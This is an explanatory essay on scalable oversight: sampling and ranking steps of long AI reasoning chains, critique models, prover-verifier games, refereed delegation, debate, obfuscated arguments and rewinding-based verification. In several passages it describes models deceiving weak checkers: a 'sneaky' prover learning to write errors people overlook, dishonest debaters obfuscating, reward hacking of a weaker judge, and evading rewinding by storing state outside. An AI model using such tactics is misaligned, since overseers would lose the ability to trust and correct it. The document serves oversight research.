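Ease of reading can make a statement seem truer. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true at about chance level, and the easy ones more often. Fluent wording might have a similar effect on someone reading a chain of reasoning, although this experiment didn't test that.

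Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether AI reasoning helps people judge an answer they can't check themselves. They recruited high school graduates and showed each one eight answers to difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Some saw only the answer, while others also saw one of four kinds of explanation. (The last column follows from the accuracy and acceptance rates in the paper.)

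| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76.0% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 64.6% | 52% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75.0% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 47% |

These results suggest that the full reasoning helped people judge answers, contrary to the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces persuade people without informing them. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by about 2, so people judged 60.4% of answers correctly instead of 53.8%. The one-sided argument fits the paper's conclusion better, since it also raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 5 points. Each group made only about 200 judgments, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. In every group,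 people accepted roughly half of the wrong answers.

### Reading a few steps at random

Suppose a chain has n steps, one of them flawed, and the director reads k steps chosen at random. The flawed step is among them with probability k/n. If the director notices a flaw in a step they read with probability q, the chance of catching it is

q × k / n

At half a minute per step, the director can read 20 steps in ten minutes. If the chain has 200 steps and q is 0.6, the chance of catching the flaw is 0.6 × 20/200, or 6%. Reading all 200 would take an hour and 40 minutes and raise the chance only to 60%.

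A random check that finds nothing therefore gives almost no reassurance about a single chain. If the director initially thought there was a 30% chance that the chain contained a flaw, checking 20 steps and finding nothing would lower that to about 29%.

Random checks are much better for judging an AI system over many chains. If a firm spot-checks 50 chains in this way and each contains one flaw, it has a 95% chance of catching at least one. The firm would learn that the system makes mistakes, but would still miss most of the flaws.

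The director can do much better by choosing which steps to read. If the flawed step were among the 20 chosen steps 80% of the time, instead of 10%, the chance of catching it would rise from 6% to 48%.

### Ranking steps by what is at stake

A sensible ranking puts a step near the top if it is likely to be wrong and an error there would probably change the decision:

priority = chance of an error × chance that the error would reverse the decision

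The break-even point helps with the second factor. The net saving in the chain is only $23,685 above that point, so the gross saving of $300,000 can fall by just 7.9% before the advice reverses. Maintenance, at $60,000, would have to rise by 39.5% to have the same effect.

A director who looked only at these percentages would first check the gross saving in step 2, which contains no error. The true maintenance figure was 50% higher than the one used, but that figure looks safe because it could change so much without changing the conclusion.

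Including the chance of an error changes the order. The percentages in the second column follow from the chain, while the chances are invented to show the method:

| Figure | Change that reverses the advice | Chance of an error | Chance that an error reverses the advice | Priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gross saving | Falls 7.9% | 1% | 40% | 0.40% |
| Annuity factor | Falls 9.9% | 1% | 35% | 0.35% |
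| Price | Rises 10.9% | 0.5% | 35% | 0.18% |
| Maintenance | Rises 39.5% | 6% | 20% | 1.20% |

Maintenance has the highest chance of an error because step 3 converts a monthly figure to a yearly one without showing the multiplication. The model only had to copy the price from the question, and step 2 shows both numbers it multiplies. The estimates don't need to be exact, because with the other figures unchanged, maintenance stays at the top unless the director puts its chance of an error below 2%.

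This method can rank only steps the model wrote. If the chain left out tax, there would be no tax step to rank, so the director should spend a minute considering what is missing before reading the selected steps.

### Where the model was unsure

The chance of an error is the harder factor to estimate, but the model's own probabilities may help. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities p over the possible next tokens:

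H = −Σ p log p

If one token has all the probability, H is zero. If two tokens are equally likely, H is 0.69.

In *REWIND*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a mathematics model with 7 billion weights answer each of 500 problems 20 times. It gave both right and wrong answers to 463 of them. The wrong answers had higher average entropy for 88% of these problems, and 112% higher on average. Entropy is also a moderately good guide to single answers. In a randomly chosen pair of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong answer has the higher average entropy about 75% of the time.

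REWIND uses entropy to choose where a model should restart a solution. It finds the token with the highest entropy, then looks back up to five tokens for the sharpest rise in entropy. From there it moves back to a nearby break, such as a full stop, and the model rewrites everything after that break. REWIND then keeps or discards the new version using a rule based on the model's probabilities.

Adding these restarts to a method that restarts at random points raised accuracy from 72.6% to 77.6%. Adding a restart at a randomly chosen break instead gave 73.2%, so 0.6 points of the gain came from making an extra attempt and the other 4.4 came from choosing a better place to restart.

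An overseer could ask for software that highlights the same places, but it would miss many errors. Of the 22.4% of problems that the model still got wrong, about a third were confident errors with no clear rise in entropy. If the model was confident in the $60,000, step 3 would not stand out from the steps around it. Ding and colleagues also had no labels for the first error, so their results don't show how often the highlighted place contains it. Restarting near the error may be enough for a model that can rewrite the rest with little compute, but a person who reads the wrong sentence learns little.

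Uncertainty can also guide an AI verifier while a model is still solving a problem. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026), the model proposes several possible next steps, and a program discards any that break a simple rule, such as by using an undefined symbol. A small scoring model ranks the rest, and the system sends more of them to a compute-heavy verifier when their scores vary widely. On competition problems, this method was more accurate than majority voting and two other standard methods, with 44% fewer calls to the verifier. However, a wide spread is a debatable sign of uncertainty, because scores also vary widely when one candidate is clearly the best.

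### How much checking an answer deserves

An overseer with several chains to review must first choose how to divide their time among them. *BudgetVerify* (Jenq and Shen, 2026) studies a similar choice for AI checks of answers about company reports. Its system accepts an answer as it is, gives it a light check or gives it a full check. The light check looks for obvious faults, such as a figure from the wrong year, and keeps the answer if it finds none. The full check hides the answer, solves the problem again from the report, runs the arithmetic on a calculator and only then compares the results.

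A light check might accept the $60,000 in step 3, while a full check would start again from the monthly bill.

A small program called a router chooses the level before any checking begins. To train it, Jenq and Shen ran all three options on thousands of questions with known answers and taught the router to choose the one with the highest value of

correct − λ × cost

Here, correct is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ is the minimum gain in accuracy that justifies a unit of computation. Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being right unchecked, 84% after a light check that uses one unit, and 90% after a full check that uses four. If λ is 0.01, the full check is best, with a value of 0.90 − 0.04 = 0.86. At 0.03 the light check is best, with 0.81, and at 0.05 no check is best.

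With six models, the router was more accurate than leaving answers unchecked, and generally more accurate than giving every answer a light check. It used fewer tokens than giving every answer a full check and came close to the same accuracy. Sometimes it was more accurate, possibly because a full check can change a right answer to a wrong one.

The router relies on signs that a person could also look for, such as a calculation with no formula, a figure with no source, or an answer in dollars to a question about percentages. Step 3 of the machine chain, for example, has a calculation with no formula.

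Dip and colleagues, whose model sometimes made its answers worse by checking them, also tested a program that decides which answers to check. On competition problems, it sent 48% of answers for checking. Final accuracy was 76.3%, compared with 75.5% when the model checked everything, but that difference could be due to chance. The share of answers that changed from right to wrong fell from 2.2% to 1.0%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. On grade-school problems, the program sent only 3% of answers for checking, and none changed from right to wrong.

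The most useful sign that an answer needed checking was that the first attempt had run out of tokens. On grade-school problems where this happened, checking raised accuracy from 15.8% to 52.6%, but checking all the finished attempts lowered their accuracy from 95.7% to 94.6%. An overseer should therefore be especially suspicious of a chain that stops abruptly. Allowing a longer first attempt worked about as well as selective checking and used fewer tokens, so it makes sense to try that before asking a person to check.

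### The cost of misses and false alarms

A missed error and a false alarm rarely cost the same. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, build this difference into a theory of how verifiers learn. Their verifier reads one chain after another and names the first wrong step in each, or reports that there is none. After each verdict, it learns the correct answer. It makes a miss if it places the error too late or overlooks it, and a false alarm if it places the error too early or reports one in a sound chain. The verifier tries to minimise

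(cost of a miss × number of misses) + (cost of a false alarm × number of false alarms)

They also study a verifier with a fixed limit on misses, and find that a limit of zero can cause a very large number of false alarms. Suppose a model uses 1,000 different shortcuts and exactly one is invalid, but the verifier has no information about which one. If it must never accept the invalid shortcut, it has to reject each shortcut the first time it appears, which can produce 999 false alarms. If it is allowed one miss, it can accept every shortcut until the invalid one turns up, and that miss is its only mistake.

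The example is extreme, but the theory also gives a limit for any set of 1,000 possible rules for judging steps. If no misses are allowed, the best verifier may make up to 999 mistakes in total. The limit falls to 44 with one miss allowed and to 18 with two. These guarantees assume that one of the 1,000 rules is exactly right and that an expert reveals the true first error after every chain, which would take more expert time than most overseers have.

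For the finance director, a miss costs far more than a false alarm. Suppose a bad purchase would lose $30,000, reading a flagged step takes half a minute of the director's time, worth $5, and q is 0.6. Reading the step is then worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 3,600 chance of containing a decisive error, since 5 / (0.6 × 30,000) is about 0.00028. On cost alone, the director should accept many false alarms. But the director has only ten minutes, so the order of the flags matters more than their number.

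### Displays that make errors easier to see

A better display can raise q, the chance that a reader notices an error in a step they read. Zhou and colleagues compared plain text with three interactive displays of the same solutions. The first highlighted the important numbers and showed one step at a time, the second presented the solution as simplified code, and the third drew it as a graph linking each number to the numbers it came from.

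| Display | Wrong step named correctly | Average time per solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| One highlighted step at a time | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Simplified code | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The improvement in accuracy is large. The graph also saved about 7 seconds per solution, but the differences in time were not statistically significant.

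The experiment provides little evidence about false alarms, because nine in ten solutions contained an error. A student who called every solution wrong would have been right 90% of the time, compared with 85.6% for students who used the graph. The displays preserved every planted error because the researchers had marked the wrong steps before a model created the graphs. In ordinary use, a model could hide an error when it turns a chain of reasoning into a graph, just as it can when it summarises the chain.

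Even with a better display, the director needs to choose which steps to read. If the director read 20 of 200 steps at random, raising q from 0.66 to 0.85 would increase the chance of catching the flaw only from 6.6% to 8.5%.

### Tracing an error upstream

A display can also help people choose which steps to check by showing which ones the conclusion depends on. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a system for reasoning chains with dozens to more than a hundred steps. ReasonDiag divides a chain into sentences and uses a language model to identify which earlier sentences each one relies on. It then checks factual claims against web sources and translates inferences into logical formulas that a program can check. Sentences that fail a check appear in red, and red lines connect them to the later sentences they affect.

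In one demonstration, a mathematics student used ReasonDiag on a 97-step calculation. The student started at the final answer, which the display marked as depending on an earlier error, and followed the red path back to the error. In a subtraction, the model had written that it needed to borrow one from the thousands column, but it had not reduced the thousands digit. The student didn't have to read the chain from the top and could ignore branches that didn't lead to the answer.

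In 13 chains with 1,171 checkable sentences, ReasonDiag found about 80% of the errors that human annotators had marked, but only about 31% of its red flags were correct. Asking GPT-5 directly about each sentence found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were correct. Chen and colleagues accepted more wrong flags in order to miss fewer errors, because they reasoned that rejecting a bad flag is quicker than searching a whole chain. That trade-off is reasonable for a director with $30,000 at stake, provided the director still reads the flags carefully after seeing several bad ones.

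Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag and rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating wrong steps. These are opinions from interviews, so they don't show how many more errors people would find with ReasonDiag than with plain text, or how much time they would save. One participant said working out the cause of an error still took a "fair amount of reasoning". Others found the display hard to follow when many lines crossed.

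### Critiques written by AI

An AI system can write an objection for the reader to judge, instead of just marking an error. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise summaries of written passages. People who saw its critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, did the same for computer code. For naturally occurring errors, human reviewers preferred the model's critiques to those written by people in 63% of cases. But the model also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so they helped mainly by filtering out false reports.

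Today's models are much stronger critics, as OSVerify's results on OpenAI's preprints show. They can still produce convincing false leads, as they did when Yeadon and colleagues gave them wrong reference answers.

In the newer test by Palod and colleagues, people who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, but they were no more accurate overall than people who saw the model's full reasoning. The benefit was modest, probably because these readers couldn't check either argument.

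A critique is most useful when the reader can check it quickly. "Twelve months at $7,500 come to $90,000, not $60,000" takes a few seconds to confirm on a calculator. "The maintenance estimate seems optimistic" might refer to the same mistake, but the director would have to find it. An overseer can ask for critiques that quote the disputed line, give the corrected figure and state whether the correction changes the decision.

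### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easier for people to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues call this property legibility in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They found that training a model only to reach correct answers on grade-school problems could make its solutions harder to follow. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes judging these solutions as judging those from a less heavily trained model.

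One way to make solutions easier to check is to train a small verifier alongside a larger model that plays two roles. The larger model is rewarded for solutions that the verifier rates as convincing, but these must be correct in its "helpful" role and wrong in its "sneaky" role. The verifier then trains on both kinds of solution, and the cycle repeats. Because a small verifier can't follow an obscure argument, the helpful model has to write clearly to earn its reward. The sneaky model's solutions train the verifier to detect misleading arguments.

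As training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful model's solutions, even though the training involved only the small verifier, not people. But the legible model achieved only about half the gain in correct answers that came from training for correctness alone. The problems were also far simpler than a 400-step valuation, and a method that suits short arithmetic may not work as well when a step depends on a forecast or a legal judgment.

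People also became less accurate at judging the sneaky model's solutions, because it had learned from the small verifier how to write errors that people overlook. Training a model to write for a checker therefore helps the overseer only if the training rewards correct solutions.

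## Using a second AI system to dispute the argument

A second AI system can help the director find the wrong step, even if the director trusts neither system. Suppose the first system reports a gain of $109,491 from the machine, and the second, asked the same question, reports a loss of $29,195. Both started from the firm's figures, so their calculations must diverge at some step. Finding that step takes much less work than checking either calculation in full.

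### Halving the disagreement

The director starts by comparing the two chains at the halfway point. After step 4, one has a net saving of $240,000 and the other has $210,000, so they first differ at or before step 4. After step 2, both have a saving of $300,000, which leaves steps 3 and 4. After step 3, one has maintenance of $60,000 and the other has $90,000. After three comparisons, the director knows that the chains first differ at step 3, and only has to multiply $7,500 by 12 to see which system is right.

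This method is called bisection. For a chain of n steps it takes about log₂(n) questions, the number of halvings that reduce n to one. A chain of 1,024 steps takes ten. If two such chains part at step 700, the search goes like this:

| Question | Compare the chains after step | Do they match? | Where they part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 512 | Yes | Steps 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | No | Steps 513–768 |
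| 3 | 640 | Yes | Steps 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | No | Steps 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | Yes | Steps 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | Yes | Steps 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | Yes | Steps 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | No | Steps 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | Yes | Steps 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | Yes | Step 700 |

A chain of a million steps would take only 20 questions.

Each comparison has to cover everything that later steps will use, not just the latest line. For example, both machine chains give an annuity factor of 4.62288 in step 5, but their net savings still differ.

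The search always ends at a step where the chains agree beforehand and disagree afterward, so at least one of them is wrong at that step. There may be other such steps. If the chains differ at step 100, agree again by step 110 and differ from step 700 onward, the search can end at either step 100 or step 700. An error at step 100 would have been corrected by step 110, so the director would have to search again to find the error that changed the advice.

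### Refereed delegation

*Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) turned bisection into a way to check hired computers. A client with a weak computer gives the same program to several servers and is guaranteed the right answer as long as at least one of them is honest.

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, explain how the client settles a dispute. A program's state after each step is everything in the computer's memory, which may be too much to send. The servers therefore send a hash, a short fingerprint that would almost certainly differ if the state did. Bisection on the hashes finds a step where both servers agree on the starting state but report different results. The client, acting as referee, reruns that step. In *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), the referee's effort is proportional to log t + log s, where t is the number of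 steps and s is the size of the memory.

Arun and colleagues adapted the method to neural networks. Their referee finds the training step where two servers' results first differ, then the single operation within that step where the difference begins, and reruns only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

The researchers first had to make honest servers produce results that matched to the last digit. Computers round their results, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different processors add numbers in different orders. They wrote software that makes every processor add in the same order, which takes about 60% more computation for a small language model.

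Chains written in ordinary language are harder to compare step by step. One sound chain about the machine might use the annuity factor while another discounts each year's saving separately, so the two would share few intermediate figures. The director could ask the second system to follow the first one's steps and give its own result for each. That would expose the $60,000, but the second system might copy a flaw in the method, such as leaving out tax.

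The guarantee also requires at least one party to be right. If every server cheats, the referee still accepts one of their outputs. If both AI systems read the firm's notes as eight months of maintenance, they will agree on $60,000 and the director will have no dispute to search.

### From computation to debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using similar disputes to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. In a zero-sum game, two systems each give an answer and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The critic can follow a single branch of the proposer's argument down to a claim the judge can check, without writing a rival chain of reasoning.

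They illustrate this with a count of prime numbers. Suppose the proposer claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. It must then give a count for each half, and it claims four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The critic disputes the second count, because the only primes from 9 to 16 are 11 and 13. The proposer then claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and the critic again disputes the second count. After two more rounds, the proposer is left claiming that 15 is prime. The judge only has to check that the counts for the halves add up in each round and that 15 is 3 × 5. A dispute about the number of primes up to a trillion would take about 40 rounds.

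The experiment in "AI safety via debate" used images of handwritten digits and a small classifier as the judge. The classifier identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, and 88.9% when two debaters chose the six pixels.

Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can settle whether this holds in a given setting. For a long chain of reasoning, the claim rests on three premises.

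The judge must be able to check the step where the dispute ends. Anyone can check whether 15 is prime, but a dispute about the machine could end at the 8% interest rate or a sales forecast, and the judge may have no good way to decide which system's figure is right.

One of the debaters must also be honest. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes this assumption as particularly worrying because it depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may not be true in a given setting. The paper adds that the debaters need suitable incentives and equal ability.

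Finally, the honest debater must be able to find the flaw. The critic in the prime-counting example could count the primes in each half, so it always knew which half to dispute. A critic that knows the total is wrong but can't tell which half is wrong has to guess.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters can exploit this last weakness. They had people debate physics questions in front of human judges and fixed several problems with the rules. For example, some debaters made an ambiguous statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The remedy was to let the opponent question a copy of the debater, saved at the moment of the statement, that wouldn't know what happened later in the debate. But they had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments.

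In an obfuscated argument, a few wrong steps among a great many make the conclusion false. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. Checking a step is unlikely to help the judge tell the two arguments apart, because every step of the correct one is right and so is almost every step of the obfuscated one.

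Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors, without finding them. The honest debater reports the test result and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above X, so it has no factors. At least one of these claims must be false, but knowing which to dispute at every round would amount to factoring the number. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trick with many intervals instead of two.

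Barnes and Christiano point out that their example probably wouldn't defeat a real debate. The honest debater could explain that checking a proof about the test is much easier than factoring the number. Failing to find a mistake in the proof is therefore good evidence that it has none, while failing to find a factor is very little evidence that the number has none.

The physics debates are more troubling because Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. Halving these arguments didn't help, because it was unclear at the early branches which half contained the mistake. Honest arguments were also long, and an error in any one of many claims could undermine them. Two of them already contained about 30 claims each when less than half written out. The debaters' estimates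 of a claim's probability differed by at most about four percentage points, such as 96% against nearly 100%. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

This evidence consists of examples from a small group of human debaters, so it shows that the problem occurs but not how often. The problem is also much less serious for some chains of reasoning than for others. A second AI system can recompute the maintenance bill and any other figure that follows from known inputs, so it can always tell which half of such a calculation is wrong. It may not be able to locate the error in a chain that combines hundreds of judgments about demand and competitors if its only reason for doubting the conclusion is that similar machines have lost money elsewhere.

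### Writing out every step

One reply is to make the proposer write the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The critic names one step, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) prove in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the judge then needs a fixed number of human judgments, however long the argument is. The honest side needs little more computation than it takes to carry out the argument, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The critic can find any flaw by checking each written step in turn.

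The proof assumes that such a text exists and is short enough for the proposer to write. A follow-up post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, explains why this assumption may fail. An AI system may have learned shortcuts that people can't follow, and the version without shortcuts could be vastly longer. Suppose a solution has 1,000 steps, each a shortcut that takes 1,000 ordinary steps to justify. The full text would have a million steps. The debaters could instead write the 1,000 shortcut steps and expand only the one they dispute, for a total of 2,000. But this requires the critic to know which step to dispute, and in an obfuscated argument the critic doesn't know.

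The proof also assumes that both debaters can predict how a person would judge each step. People disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the result to uncertain judgments. Their example is a review of research on caffeine and learning. The proposer predicts that three-quarters of readers would find a clear flaw in one study. If the critic disputes this, a sample of people read the study, and the proposer wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

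In that version, the number of human judgments grows with K², where K measures how far small errors in the predictions can shift the final answer. If no prediction is off by more than 1 percentage point, the probability of a given answer may shift by up to K percentage points. K can be as large as the number of steps, but the method saves work only when K is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is 20 for a chain of 400 steps. With the constants in the printed protocol, even K = 1 takes millions of judgments of the disputed step, so the theorem describes how the number of judgments grows and is not a procedure that a firm could follow.

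### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, does not require the critic to find the flaw. The proposer divides its claim into smaller ones, and the critic estimates the probability that each is true. The proposer must then choose one of these claims and say whether the critic's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge. The proposer earns rewards for correctly saying whether the critic's estimates are too high or too low.

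Suppose the proposer offers 100 claims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The critic can give each claim a 99% chance of being true and still maintain that the conclusion is false. This moves the burden of locating the flaw to the proposer, which created it. The proposer can't name a probability that is badly wrong, because whichever claim it picks is most likely true, and the critic was then off by only one percentage point. If the proposer obfuscates again in the next round, the critic's error shrinks to a hundredth of a point.

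An honest proposer pays for this, because a critic can also cast doubt on a sound argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many true claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being changed from true to false or the reverse, the conclusion has at most a

ρ × ε

chance of changing.

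They give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective, where the conclusion follows the majority. Overturning that conclusion requires reversing a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If someone picks that quarter at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being reversed and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. In a 400-step chain where every step must hold, reversing one step at random gives each step only a 1/400 chance of changing, but the conclusion still fails, so ρ is 400.

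If the proposer can't find a stable way to divide a true claim, it loses the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, since the rules provide no way to distinguish a fragile true argument from a false one. The guarantee against false claims holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The bound on the critic's computation contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of claims at each division. With ten claims, that factor is about a billion.

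This theorem's history shows how hard a wrong step can be to spot. The first version of the paper had an error in the definition of stability that undermined the main result. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and joined the paper as authors.

Those three also helped to develop a simpler set of rules, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The critic may object that the proposer's division is too sensitive to single errors, and the proposer loses if the objection is right. Otherwise, the critic picks a claim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. If the proposer is lying, the critic has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false claim at each level.

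In the majority example, if the conclusion is false, the proposer has misdescribed at least a quarter of the studies it calls favourable, so checking one at random exposes an error at least a quarter of the time. If the proposer calls only 50 of 99 studies favourable, a single misdescribed study overturns the conclusion, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it.

When claims rest on other claims, the chances of catching a lie at each level multiply. With three levels and ρ = 4, a single debate catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/64, so 191 debates would catch it 95% of the time. If each claim divides into 99, reading everything would mean checking 970,299 claims. Unlike the earlier method, this one works for each individual question. Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules that use human judgment only by asking for verdicts can do substantially better. An argument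 that depends on every step therefore takes a lot of work to check under any such rules, and the remaining hope is to avoid making such arguments.

### Robust arguments

A robust argument is one whose conclusion survives a given fraction of wrong steps. More exactly, an argument is ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the answers that it relies on can't change its result. If somebody reports a false result for such an argument, more than a fraction ε of the answers behind it must be wrong. An overseer who checks answers at random will then find a wrong one after about 1/ε checks on average. The chance that t checks all miss is at most

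(1 − ε)ᵗ

| Share of answers that must be wrong | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
| --- | --- |
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| One answer in 400 | 380 of the 400 |

In the last row, one wrong step is enough to make the result false, so ε is 1/n and sampling costs about as much as reading everything. For the larger shares, the number of checks doesn't depend on the length of the argument. Ten thousand answers need no more checking than a hundred. (The table assumes that the overseer recognises every wrong answer on seeing it. If they notice only 60%, the number of checks rises by roughly two-thirds.)

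The chain of reasoning about the machine is not robust, because one wrong step out of eight reversed the advice. Chen and colleagues suggest adding robustness through redundancy, by asking a question in several ways or asking several people and taking the majority answer. The director could get nine separate valuations of the machine. If eight of the nine would weigh against buying when done correctly, at least four of those eight would have to go wrong before a majority favored buying.

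Shared mistakes usually weaken a majority vote, but they are easy to find by checking a sample. If all nine valuations used eight months of maintenance, the director would see the error in the first one they compared with the firm's bill. Repeating the valuation doesn't help, though, when the decision is near its break-even point, where sound valuations might split five to four.

### Rewinding the model

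Robustness also lets a verifier check one AI system without an honest opponent. Chen and colleagues showed in July 2026 that a single untrusted system can prove the result of a robust computation to a much weaker verifier. No such method can work for every computation that uses human judgment, because when the result depends on every judgment, the verifier has to check them all.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) made this more efficient by rewinding the model, which an overseer can't do with a person. Whoever runs the model can save its state, ask it a question, then restore the saved state and ask a different one, and the model will have no memory of the first question.

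The model first works out a complete record of its computation, including a claimed answer for every judgment along the way. Because the record may be enormous, the verifier requests single entries instead of reading it all. Before each new request, it restores the model to its state just after fixing the record. The model therefore can't adjust an answer to fit its other answers, just as if it had written everything down in advance. The verifier uses some entries to test whether the record leads to the reported result, then samples about 1/ε claimed judgments and checks them against the real source, such as a human expert.

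This method doesn't require an honest party, and it works even against a model with unlimited computing power. It fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore, such as an outside file.

Guan and colleagues used images of handwritten digits to measure how much a verifier has to check as a computation grows. In their computation, a classifier judged many views of an image, each with six random pixels, and the output was whether more than half of its verdicts named a given digit. The number of views ranged from 2⁸ (256) to 2²⁶ (about 67 million). The verifier had to check a median of about 76 verdicts, and the median stayed between 74 and 80 at every size.

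This number comes from the formula for robust arguments. The median ε was about 0.31, and the researchers wanted a less than one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. At that ε, their sampling rule requires 77 checks.

The experiment is far from a realistic test of oversight, as its authors say. They selected 50 images whose results were already robust. For a simple majority vote, a verifier could estimate the result by sampling about 76 views itself, without any proof from the model. The method should be more useful when later questions depend on earlier answers, but this computation had no such questions. The model's side took about 60 times as long as computing the result directly, and the verifier saved time only above roughly seven million views. The comparison would be more favorable if each verdict required slow human work instead of a table lookup. The experiment also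 counted no overhead for saving and restoring the model, but a large language model would have some.

The method applies to a computation with a precise description, so a firm would also need someone to state which judgments the advice about the machine depends on and how they combine, and then show that the result is robust.

### Debate in practice

Recent experiments have tested simpler forms of debate, in which a judge reads a short exchange and gives a verdict. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy declined after an early peak. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared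 with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

The critic also needed a word limit. Without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they may have cut useful explanations. The judge decided only whether the final answer was correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether debate helps a judge find the wrong step.

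*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, without any training. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs and made no difference in the other two, compared with hearing only the proposer. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism for itself. In the two pairs that didn't improve, the judge checked much less when there was a critic and treated the objection itself as evidence. Five pairs are too few to show that this pattern holds generally. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds added no measurable improvement.

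People may gain more from debate than weaker AI judges do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 human judgments across five experiments, in which people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Questioning a single AI adviser made no significant difference, and results for AI judges were mixed. The topics weren't calculations, so readers couldn't settle a dispute by working out a sum.
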